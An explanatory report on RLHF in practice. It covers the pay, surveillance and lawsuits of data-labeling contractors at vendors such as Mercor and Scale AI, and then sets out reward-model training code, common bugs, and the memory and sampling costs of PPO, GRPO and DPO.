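Her next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later. This time she graded conversations between chatbots and real users. Managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to do as many as possible before the tasks ran out. Her third project resembled the first, except that her prompts had to make the model fail. She had the same amount of time and earned $8 an hour less. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to had seen demands rise while time limits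 and pay shrank.

Mercor's monitoring software, Insightful, tracks working time to the second and can mark some of it as unproductive, which may reduce a worker's pay. Chris, a television producer, switched Insightful off while he read the instructions so that he would seem faster. When he went over the target time, he stopped the timer and finished the task unpaid. Another worker's target fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful and used chatbots to help write the prompts.

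Vendors say they need the software to count hours and catch people who use AI, because they sell human expertise. In her case, though, the shorter deadline seems to have caused the cheating, and the software did not stop it.

Projects can also end and restart on worse terms. Lindsay, an illustrator, was one of about 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos for Mercor at $21 an hour. Mercor had said the project would run until the end of the year, but ended it in early November 2025. It then invited the same people to do the same job for $16 an hour. The new Slack group had no team leaders and no help channel.

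Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. This is partly true, because the stops and starts begin with developers, who wait to see how a batch affects the model, then change the request, stop buying or try another vendor. A vendor that has already quoted a price may cut pay when new instructions make tasks slower. But this doesn't explain why pay for tagging the same videos suddenly fell by 24%.

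Some people do well from the work. Dzieza met a playwright who earned $10,000 a month and a chemist who had also found jobs playing poker and singing for AI. R liked looking for problems the model couldn't solve, but Outlier later closed his account for a violation it refused to describe.

### The AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the most detailed study of US data workers among these sources, but the groups that produced it have a stake in the subject. The Alphabet Workers Union produced it with its parent union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), and the advocacy group TechEquity, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025). The Alphabet Workers Union organises some of the workers the report describes.

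Between April and July 2025 the researchers surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questions on union members, then spread the survey through social media and workers' own networks. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, and even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Many respondents rated search results or moderated content instead of comparing chatbot answers.

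The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance through their employer. Independent contractors earned a median of about $21 an hour, so not all of them were highly paid specialists.

Unpaid waiting reduces these wages further. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. For someone with the median pay and hours, eight unpaid hours a week would reduce the effective hourly wage from $15 to about $11.80. More than half also took unpaid tests to qualify for jobs that sometimes never materialised.

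Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, nearly always without pay. One former Outlier worker regained access after three months because a manager he knew intervened. He concluded that an automated system had flagged him for no good reason.

The report states that 87% of respondents regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training. This headline figure sounds worse than the underlying answers because it includes 37% who said this happened only sometimes, defined as at least once a month. Still, 46% said it happened several times a week or more.

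Labelers who test a model's safety have to read or watch the material that the model is supposed to refuse or recognise. Employers had asked 70% of respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said their employer would fire them if they didn't sign. One Telus worker, who had watched videos of people dying and cats being tortured, feared that opting out would leave them with no tasks. Only 1% had a time limit on such work, and 62% said their employer offered no mental health support.

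Even so, many respondents wanted to keep their jobs if conditions improved. They valued working from home at hours they chose, and some could not manage an ordinary workplace because of illness, disability or caring for relatives. A third reported a disability.

About half of respondents (52%) believed that they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought it would replace their own. Demand for a particular skill can run out. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to write three or four successful prompts and checklists a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to find one question that the model couldn't answer. He had been out of work for five months when they spoke. Mercor (2026) argues that overall demand will keep growing, because AI agents still have to learn countless workplace tasks and the habits of individual companies. Overall demand could grow while linguists remain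 out of work, because the new jobs may be for people with other skills, such as teachers or human-resources managers.

### Lawsuits and organising

Most of the lawsuits depend on whether labelers are employees. In the United States, an independent contractor has no legal right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or compensation for injuries at work. By March 2026, workers had filed three class-action suits against Mercor in six months, after similar suits against Surge AI and Scale AI. The workers argue that the vendors control them too much for them to count as independent contractors. They say the vendor trains people for a new kind of work that they can do only on its own platform.

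The video project paid $16 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage and would be unlawful for ordinary employees there. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively recruit in states with a higher minimum, but that workers already there could continue.

Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over worker classification, unpaid waiting time, screen monitoring and psychological harm, according to bianet. The settlement does not decide whether the claims were legally valid.

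Labelers have had some success through unions. Google's search raters won a pay rise in 2023, from as little as $10 an hour to $14. In 2024, workers at Accenture who wrote help pages for Google negotiated a contract with 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks' severance pay and a ban on keystroke monitoring. By 2025, GlobalLogic's raters were campaigning for standard pay and paid leave, and alleged that the company had retaliated against people who spoke out.

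These groups had a lasting employer to bargain with. Platform workers may not know one another, and circe reports that Outlier forbids them to talk to each other on its site. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, compares data workers with Uber drivers but thinks they are easier to replace. Uber needs drivers in a particular city, while a data vendor can recruit wherever people will accept lower pay. The economist Daron Acemoglu suggests union-like organisations that would own data collectively, so that workers couldn't undercut one another.

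### How working conditions affect the data

Low pay and sudden dismissals matter even to a developer that cares only about the data, because labelers who leave take what they learned during calibration with them. The survey's respondents had been with their current employer for a median of only one year. A developer can also lose the benefit of that learning when labelers are frequently reassigned. One GlobalLogic worker had become good at judging a model's accuracy and tone before the company began giving her unrelated tasks every day.

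More than half of the respondents with a target time said it was often too short for accurate work. One Telus worker described having five paid minutes to check a video that might last three hours.

The earlier estimate that a labeler picks the better answer 84% of the time gives a rough idea of what haste costs. Suppose that haste turns a fifth of the judgements into coin tosses. Accuracy then falls to

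0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.77

If a fifth of the labels are random, their overall advantage over guessing shrinks by a fifth, so measuring a preference with the same precision takes about 1/0.8² ≈ 1.56 times as many labels. A buyer would need a discount of 36% per label to break even. A 24% discount saves money only if it makes less than about 13% of the labels random.

This assumes that hurried labelers make random mistakes, but they may take shortcuts that lead them to make the same ones. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater, said that he and his colleagues were told to ask Google's own chatbot, Gemini, about facts they didn't know, because researching them took too long. If Gemini is wrong, its mistake enters the training data as a human judgement, and collecting more labels won't average it out.

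Bad instructions may do as much damage as haste. One fact-checker in the survey guessed that they caused 75% of unusable work, but the survey did not measure error rates. A vendor could test the effects of deadlines and pay by varying them among similar labelers, then comparing how often each group agrees with experts.

### Depending on one vendor

In late March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. The code stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. Mercor confirmed a breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The Next Web, citing court filings and the hackers'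 claims, reported that the data may include Social Security numbers and that more than 40,000 people could be affected.

The breach may also have exposed how Mercor's customers choose their data and instruct their labelers, and a competitor could learn a lot from that. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to two sources cited in WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack* reported that some contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects.

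By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action suits. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports claims that the breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Some plaintiffs also allege that Mercor trained AI models on the interviews. Mercor strongly disputes the claims, which it calls speculative. The breach doesn't seem to have driven its customers away, judging by its reported revenue in June.

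A vendor can also come under a competitor's influence. Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, in a deal that circe puts at $14 billion. Scale had sold data to OpenAI and Anthropic, and any rival of Meta that remained a customer would be sending its instructions to a company Meta partly owned.

A developer can protect itself by splitting the work between vendors, but each new group of labelers has to learn the guidelines, and the vendors' data may differ in quality, as it did with Llama 2. If the developer keeps its own copies of the guidelines, the comparisons and the record of who made each judgement, it can at least use them to train and check the next group.

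## Reward modelling code: from comparisons to a score

Once a developer has comparisons, it needs code that turns them into a score. This code is short, but many mistakes in it raise no error message. The program still returns a number for every answer, and the team may notice the fault only when the policy performs badly.

### Turning a language model into a scorer

A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token it reads. The hidden state summarises the text so far, and in Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096 numbers. The model's last layer converts the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. To make a reward model, a developer replaces this layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to give a single number.

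The code reads the score at the answer's last token because a hidden state reflects only the text up to its own position, so only the last token's hidden state reflects the whole answer. In *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course, Lambert implements the whole reward model in fewer than twenty lines of code.

Developers usually train a reward model from a fine-tuned model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting points and tested whether they could pick the one right answer out of four. The one trained from the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 64.9, and the one trained from Meta's fine-tuned version scored 72.8.

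### The Bradley-Terry loss

A comparison records only which answer won, so the code needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives every answer a strength p, which is always positive, and assumes that a judge prefers answer i to answer j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). A neural network's output can be negative, so the code treats the output r as the logarithm of the strength, p = e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) then gives

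P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training tries to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising, on average over all comparisons,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is σ(0.8), or 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeler had preferred the other answer, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. When both scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A new reward model should start near that loss, since its scores don't yet separate good answers from bad ones.

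The loss also determines how much each pair changes the two scores. The change is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the outcome that contradicts the label, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Once the model has learned the general pattern, a mislabelled pair therefore changes the scores more than a correctly labelled one.

Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

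### Scoring one answer or judging two

A model trained this way is pointwise, meaning it scores one answer at a time. Nie and colleagues also trained a pairwise model, which outputs the probability that one of two answers is better. They put the preferred answer first or second at random, because if it always came first, the model could reach perfect accuracy in training by learning the position alone.

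A pairwise model can compare details directly, such as two different dates for the same event. This may be why Meta's pairwise models gained slightly more from training than the pointwise ones. But reinforcement learning needs a score for every rollout. With eight rollouts to one prompt, a pointwise model scores eight answers, while a pairwise model has 28 pairs to compare. Pairwise results can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

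Nie and colleagues trained the policy on the pointwise model's scores, then evaluated it with both the pointwise and pairwise models. The pairwise model is a partial check because the policy wasn't trained on its scores. But both models learned from the same comparisons, so they may share some mistakes.

### Preparing the text

Developers seldom publish their bugs, so the symptoms described in this and the next two parts are inferred from how the code works, except for those observed in one experiment with flipped labels.

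The first module is the data schema, which fixes the fields in each record. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation for the reward trainer in the open library TRL, specifies a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, with the prompt in its own field or at the start of both. NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* uses a list of answers ranked from 0, the best. Someone used to ratings, where a higher number is better, could easily reverse every pair. The reward model would still do well on held-out pairs from the same faulty file, but it would do worse than chance on an outside test.

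Malik and colleagues flipped labels to make bad reward models for comparison. The worst scored 6.1 on their test, where guessing would score about 25. Training a policy with it lowered the policy's average score on nine benchmarks from 54.1 to 38.0.

Conversion scripts can also lose data. Hugging Face's example script for a public collection of chatbot votes deletes all ties and keeps only the first prompt and answer of each conversation. A team that copied it for longer conversations would train only on the opening exchanges.

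The chat template then converts a list of messages into one text, with markers that show who is speaking. Model families use different markers, and Lambert warns that a small mismatch between template and tokenizer can break training. TRL applies the template automatically to data stored as messages, but not to plain text. The typical bug is to train with the template and score without it, which makes scores erratic during reinforcement learning even though held-out accuracy looks normal. A template may also insert a start marker that the tokenizer then adds again. Engineers can catch both mistakes by comparing the exact tokens that the training and scoring programs produce for the same conversation.

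The tokenizer module also pads shorter texts so that all texts in a batch have equal length. Suppose a text has 10 tokens and the longest in its batch has 16. If the padding goes on the right, code that counts the real tokens will find the last one in position 10. If the padding goes on the left, the real tokens occupy positions 7 to 16, and the same code reads the fourth token, which is probably part of the prompt. Accuracy then stays low, and an answer's score changes with the length of the other texts in the batch. Scoring one answer alone and then in a batch exposes the problem, because the two scores should match. *Reward Modeling (RM)*, which documents the reward modelling script of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), specifies padding on the right.

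By default, TRL drops any pair in which either text is longer than 1,024 tokens. Training runs normally, but the reward model is not trained on long answers and may score them poorly. The only early sign is a smaller dataset, so the records are worth counting after loading.

The batching module determines which comparisons the model trains on together. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight comparisons. If the code shuffles the comparisons, the model can train on the same answer at eight different moments in one pass. It may then memorise answers, making the training loss fall much faster than the held-out loss. OpenAI avoided this for InstructGPT by keeping all comparisons from one prompt in the same batch. It also divided each prompt's loss by its number of comparisons, so a prompt with nine answers counted no more than a prompt with four. Grouping also saves computation,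 because the model can score each of the nine answers once instead of scoring two answers for each of 36 pairs. TRL shuffles its records by default and has no field for such groups, so a team with rankings has to add the grouping itself.

### Training and testing

The loss takes three lines of code. A reversed sign has the same effect as flipped labels, but it also shows up as low accuracy on the training data. If the code computes the sigmoid before taking the logarithm, the sigmoid for a badly misjudged pair can round to zero, especially in 16-bit arithmetic, and the reported loss becomes infinite. Standard libraries have a combined log-sigmoid function that avoids this.

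Some teams subtract a margin from the difference in scores when labelers strongly preferred one answer. With a margin of 1, the earlier difference of 0.8 becomes −0.2 and the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.80, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta used a margin for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk. The April 2025 edition of Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* explained how to supply margins in an extra column, but the 2026 edition's description of the loss omits this. A team with an old dataset that includes margins should check that changing them still changes the loss.

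Another bug can affect teams that save memory by training only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an unchanged original model. The new scoring layer starts with random weights, so the code has to train and save it along with the adapters. Hugging Face tells users to request this explicitly. If they forget, the reward model may do well during training but give nonsense scores later, because reloading it fills the scoring layer with new random weights.

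Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. TRL reports accuracy on training data but runs no held-out test unless the user turns it on. The typical bug is splitting the data by comparison instead of by prompt, which lets answers from the training set into the test set. The symptom is implausibly high accuracy, such as 95% when each comparison has one label and the labellers agree with one another 73% of the time.

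Even a properly measured held-out score covers only answers like those already collected. When Nie and colleagues trained the twelfth version of their chat model, the reward model preferred its answers to the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, but on 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. After release, the number of people using its characters barely changed, and usage per active user fell by 2.9%, though with some statistical uncertainty. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

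### Delivering the score to the policy

Adding a constant to all scores does not change the loss, so one reward model's scores may centre on 0 and another's on 50. TRL has an option, off by default, to add a small penalty that pulls scores towards zero, equal to 0.01 times the square of the two scores' sum. For scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the penalty is about 0.026. If both scores drop by 0.8, to 0.4 and −0.4, the penalty falls to zero and the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same.

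Adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change which policy is best, but it matters when code compares scores with a fixed number. Nie and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the best one if its score passed a threshold, and fine-tuned on the kept answers. If a team replaces the reward model but not the threshold, this filter might keep almost everything or almost nothing.

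The spread of the scores also affects reinforcement learning. If a new reward model's scores are spread twice as widely, the same KL coefficient β constrains the policy only half as strongly relative to the reward, so the KL divergence climbs faster than it did in the last project.

During reinforcement learning, a server usually holds the reward model, receives prompts and the policy's answers, and returns scores. OpenRLHF, an open framework for this stage, runs the reward model separately from the policy. Servers can fail in ways that don't show up in the reward model's held-out accuracy. Lambert advises sorting answers by length before scoring to reduce padding. If the server doesn't restore the original order, the scores go to the wrong answers, and the policy fails to improve even though the reward model works. Answers that hit the length limit also cause problems, because they stop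 mid-sentence and the reward model was trained on complete answers.

A third fault is leaving on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The same answer then gets a different score each time. Hugging Face and Ai2 both switch dropout off even while training the reward model. A team can test the server as a whole by saving a hundred answers with their scores from the training program, then sending the answers through the server before each run and checking that the scores match.

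### One epoch or several

Reward models are usually trained for only one epoch, or one pass through the training data, because they might memorise the comparisons if they saw them again. Malik and colleagues tested this while training about 120 reward models with 8 billion parameters. The table shows scores on their test for models with the same starting point and data. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update.

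| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

A second epoch helped at the two lower learning rates, but at the highest rate every extra epoch made the results worse. TRL's defaults in August 2026 were three epochs and a learning rate of 0.0001, five times the highest in the table. Those defaults look risky for full training of an 8-billion-parameter model, but they have to cover models of many sizes, and small models or adapters can often be trained at a higher rate.

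The comparisons behind this table came from an AI judge. People's choices may be noisier, which would give the reward model more errors to memorise over repeated passes. The number of epochs may matter less for the finished policy than for the test. The policy trained with the reward model that scored 49.8 had a benchmark average of 60.2, about the same as policies trained with much better reward models. An extra epoch took 64 GPU-hours, which is little enough for a team to try both settings.

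### One reward model or two

Helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each when it built Llama 2. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of comparisons, separately and together. Their results suggest that one model can learn both helpfulness and safety, at least when the labels don't contradict each other.

| Training data | Factuality | Safety |
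|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 comparisons | 74.3 | 81.1 |
| Skywork comparisons | 62.9 | 88.0 |
| Both | 73.3 | 89.8 |

The combined model nearly matched the better result on factuality and beat both on safety. However, OpenAI told its labelers to put safety first on one batch and helpfulness first on another, and no labelers in this experiment were given such instructions. If half the labels on similar prompts favour a helpful answer and half favour a refusal, the loss is lowest when both answers get the same score. The single model then gives the policy no guidance on the prompts where the developer needs it.

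Using a separate model for each judgement should make reuse easier, since a developer that changes its safety rules could retrain one model and keep the other. But the developer also has to run another large model during training and decide how to combine two scores with different ranges. A single model seems the better start for a small team whose labelers all follow one set of guidelines.

### Three open codebases

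The table compares three open codebases that can train reward models. The last row is partly an inference from their documentation.

| | TRL | Open Instruct | NeMo RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Hugging Face | Ai2 | NVIDIA |
| Reward modelling code | A stable part of the library | A script that follows the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues | A guide and built-in data loaders |
| Provided | Templates, tokenizing, loss, optional centring, adapters, training metrics | Loss, training and held-out metrics, a one-GPU test run, the command behind a released model | Ranked-answer format, automatic download of the HelpSteer3 and Tülu 3 comparisons |
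| Left to the user | Converting data, grouping by prompt, choosing a held-out set, checking the defaults | Adapting a research script to other models and data | Converting private data to its format |

TRL is the safest choice for a new project. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* lists reward modelling among the library's stable trainers and describes a separate experimental part for less settled methods. The index in Hugging Face's *TRL* places PPO in that experimental part. A team that copied InstructGPT with TRL would have stable code for the reward model and experimental code for the PPO step that uses it.

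TRL's documentation can mislead because it calls the tool a trainer for outcome-supervised reward models, although the tool uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert reserves the term "outcome-supervised reward model" for a different design, which learns from single answers marked right or wrong and estimates at every token whether the answer will be correct.

Open Instruct is more useful to a team that wants to reproduce a published result. Malik and colleagues trained their reward models with it, and one command repeats the training of Ai2's Tülu 3 reward model on eight machines. However, Ai2 may now be paying less attention to reward modelling. In March 2026, its *Welcome to Open Instruct* listed code for supervised fine-tuning, DPO (which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but didn't mention reward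 model training. It linked to reward models for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 but not for the newer Olmo 3. A team that adopts the reward model training script may therefore have to maintain it themselves.

### What a new base model changes

A team can rerun all this code with few changes for a new version, but for a new generation some parts carry over and others need work. No source here measures how much work, so the division below is based mainly on how the parts function.

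The data schema should be reusable with a later model if the team stored its comparisons as messages, since saved tokens are useless with a different tokenizer. The loss can be reused because it takes in only two numbers, regardless of which model produced them. The tests can be reused too, including the padding check and the held-out comparisons, but the saved scores for checking the server need replacing. Experiment records remain useful because they show which ideas failed last time and how accurate the old model was on the held-out comparisons. That accuracy can be compared with the new model's, although the scores themselves can't.

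The tokenizer and chat template have to change with the base model. With newer formats, the team may also have to decide which parts of the model's output to give the reward model. OpenAI's Harmony format, for example, puts private reasoning, tool calls and the final answer in separate channels. A team could keep its old reward model and translate between tokenizers, but Malik and colleagues found this complicated to implement and used only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer.

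Software support can lag behind too. When Ai2 released its OLMo 2 reward models, Transformers, the library that normally loads such models, was due to support them only in a future release, according to *OLMo 2 1124 7B RM*. If the new model is larger, the team also has to redo the parallelism, which is how the code divides the model among accelerators. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes before training starts, more than an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold.

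A team that changes the base model has to search again for good hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, a second epoch raised the score of a reward model built on a Llama 3.1 fine-tune by 3.5 points. With the same data and learning rate, it raised the score of one built on Qwen 2.5 by only 0.3 points.

Library updates can break old code even when the base model stays the same. Between April 2025 and August 2026, TRL renamed the fields for pre-tokenized data and doubled its default learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.0001. An old script that relied on the default would now train differently without warning. The experiment record should therefore include the library version and every setting, even those left at their defaults.

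## Reinforcement learning code and the hardware it runs on

The reward model scores answers, and separate code uses those scores to improve the policy. This code samples answers from the policy, collects their scores and uses them to update billions of weights. It is longer than reward modelling code and needs far more hardware. InstructGPT used PPO, and the algorithms that need less computation are easiest to understand as PPO with parts removed.

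### One PPO step

PPO uses four models: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a value model. The value model predicts, at each point in an answer, how much reward the policy will still earn. Programmers often call the policy the actor and the value model the critic.

A step begins when a sampling engine, a program that runs language models quickly, receives a batch of prompts. In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the framework of that name with batches of 1,024 prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and the policy answers in 200 tokens.

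The other three models then process the finished answer, each in a single pass. The code calculates the KL penalty token by token. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gave it 0.20, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.41. Multiplying this by β, which is 0.01 in OpenRLHF's example script, gives a penalty of 0.004 for that token. If the logarithms for all 200 tokens add up to 20, the total penalty is 0.2, which reduces a reward model score of 1.2 to 1.0.

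Next, the code works out which tokens deserve the credit. A token's advantage measures how much better things went than the value model had predicted. The usual method, generalized advantage estimation, starts with the surprise at each token t (leaving out a discount factor that language-model code usually sets to 1):

δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

V_t is the value model's prediction just before token t. The reward r_t is the token's KL cost with a minus sign, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. The advantage adds the later surprises, each with less weight than the one before:

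A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

If λ is 1, this sum equals the reward from token t onwards minus V_t. If the value model predicted 0.7 before the first token, that token's advantage is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. A smaller λ makes the advantages less noisy but more dependent on the value model, which may be wrong.

Training then makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. It maximises the average of

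min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

where ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability at the time of sampling. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. If a good token had a probability of 0.20, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.24. For a bad token, it stops rewarding decreases below 0.16. Hu and colleagues split each batch into groups of 128 rollouts and updated the policy after each group, so by the eighth update the policy was no longer quite the model that had written the answers. The limits discourage it from moving too far on old evidence.

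The code trains the value model at the same time to predict the rewards the answers received. In OpenRLHF's recipe, the value model starts from the reward model's weights and has a learning rate 18 times the policy's. Finally, the code sends the policy's new weights to the sampling engine, and the next step begins.

### Why sampling takes so long

A language model writes one token at a time, and for every token the GPU reads the model's weights from memory. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 1,000 passes, while the reward model can score it in one. The inference engine can work on many answers in the same pass, but each answer needs its own cache of intermediate results, so GPU memory limits how many it can generate at once.

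Hu, Wu and colleagues timed each stage for Llama 2 models on 16 or 32 A800 GPUs. Sampling took 56% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model, 61% for 13 billion, 47% for 34 billion and 50% for 70 billion. Training took between 29% and 40%, and scoring took most of the rest.

Longer answers tend to raise sampling's share of training time. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, measured a share of 65% on 64 GPUs and 73% on 128 while training a 32-billion-parameter model to reason. The longest 1% of answers were more than ten times the median length. A batch has to wait for its slowest answer, and extra GPUs don't help much because the model has to write each answer in order.

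The wait for sampled answers can be long. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) estimates that one H100 GPU would need 3.7 hours to sample 512 answers of 32,000 tokens each from a 32-billion-parameter model, or 14 minutes if each answer were 2,000 tokens.

Sampling doesn't always take most of the time, though. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained five smaller models on four H200 GPUs in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, and sampling took between 37% and 67% of the time.

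### Fitting a 70-billion-parameter policy into memory

A frozen model needs about 2 bytes of memory per parameter. A model in training commonly needs 16. Of these, 2 hold the weight and 2 hold its gradient, the direction and size of the change that would improve it. The other 12 hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the optimizer, usually Adam, uses to calculate how much to change the weight. The PPO column below applies these figures to four models of 70 billion parameters each. All memory figures in the table are in gigabytes.

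| | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, in training | 1,120 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Value model, in training | 1,120 | none | none |
| Reference model, frozen | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Reward model, frozen | 140 | 140 | none |
| Total | 2,520 | 1,400 | 1,260 |
| Accelerators of 80 GB, at least | 32 | 18 | 16 |

These figures are minimums because they leave out activations (intermediate results that training needs), the caches for sampling, and any separate copy of the policy in the sampling engine, which takes another 140 GB. Storing gradients at 4 bytes each, as Sheng, Wu and colleagues did in *HybridFlow* (2024), would raise PPO's total to 2,800 GB, or 35 accelerators.

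A team with fewer accelerators can move some of this data to ordinary computer memory, which is slower. Hu, Wu and colleagues did this with the optimizer's data when they trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with PPO on 32 GPUs. They put the four models on 16 of the GPUs and used the other 16 to run four copies of the policy for sampling.

The figures in the table also apply only if all four models are the same size. If the reward model and the value model each had 6 billion parameters, the size of InstructGPT's reward models, PPO would need only 1,368 GB. Dropping the value model would then save 96 GB instead of 1,120 GB.

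### What GRPO and DPO remove

GRPO has no value model, so it judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Tian and colleagues give the formula for the advantage of answer i, whose reward is R_i:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy answers the career prompt four times and the reward model scores them 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.5. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.64, so the advantages are 1.09, 0.62, −0.16 and −1.55. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if the first answer contains four good ideas and one silly one, GRPO makes the silly one more probable too.

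This formula makes it easier to replace the reward model. If a new reward model spreads its scores twice as widely, the standard deviation doubles too and the advantages stay the same. GRPO code that applies the KL penalty separately from the reward can therefore keep its old β. But when a group's scores are nearly identical, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences that may be noise.

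GRPO saves memory but requires more sampling. Hugging Face says it takes 8 to 32 answers per prompt to get reliable advantages, and a group can't be used until its slowest answer is finished. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids groups by sampling one answer per prompt and comparing it with the batch average. With extra safeguards, training stayed stable for 6,000 updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,450 on a 30-billion-parameter one.

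DPO does without sampling as well. It trains the policy directly on stored comparisons, with this loss:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) ] )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, except that an answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The reference model never changes, so the code can compute its probabilities once, save them and unload the model, leaving only the policy's 1,120 GB in memory. A team doesn't need a sampling engine or weight transfers, and can use much the same code as for supervised fine-tuning.

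However, the policy gets no feedback on its current answers. It also can't learn from prompts that have no comparisons, whereas PPO can use any prompt as long as the reward model scores the answers accurately. The project also produces no separate reward model that could filter answers or score a later policy.

Hu, Wu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using the same preference data for DPO and for PPO's reward model. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers to the SFT model's 63.5% of the time; for the DPO model, the figure was 60.1%. Both figures have a standard error of 3.8 points, so 160 test prompts were too few to tell the methods apart. The PPO model's answers were also 12% longer, which may have influenced GPT-4's choices.

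### Placing the models and moving the weights

Models that share GPUs run one at a time. Putting them on separate GPUs allows them to run at the same time, but some GPUs sit idle until other models finish. In one layout that Sheng and colleagues describe, the GPUs for the policy and the value model are idle a third of the time.

Their tests suggest that the best layout depends on the size of the cluster. Sharing was fastest on 16 to 64 GPUs, where each model could keep all of them busy. On 128 GPUs, with models of 13 billion parameters, the fastest layout used 64 GPUs for the policy, 32 for the value model and 16 for each of the other two. HybridFlow includes a program that estimates the speed of possible layouts and picks one in at most half an hour.

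Sampling and training also work best with the policy divided in different ways. Training code might split a 7-billion-parameter model into eight parts, one per GPU, while a sampling engine may work faster with four copies of the model, each split into two parts. In one test by Sheng and colleagues, splitting the model into two parts instead of eight for sampling cut the sampling time by 60%. The code therefore has to rearrange the weights as well as move them.

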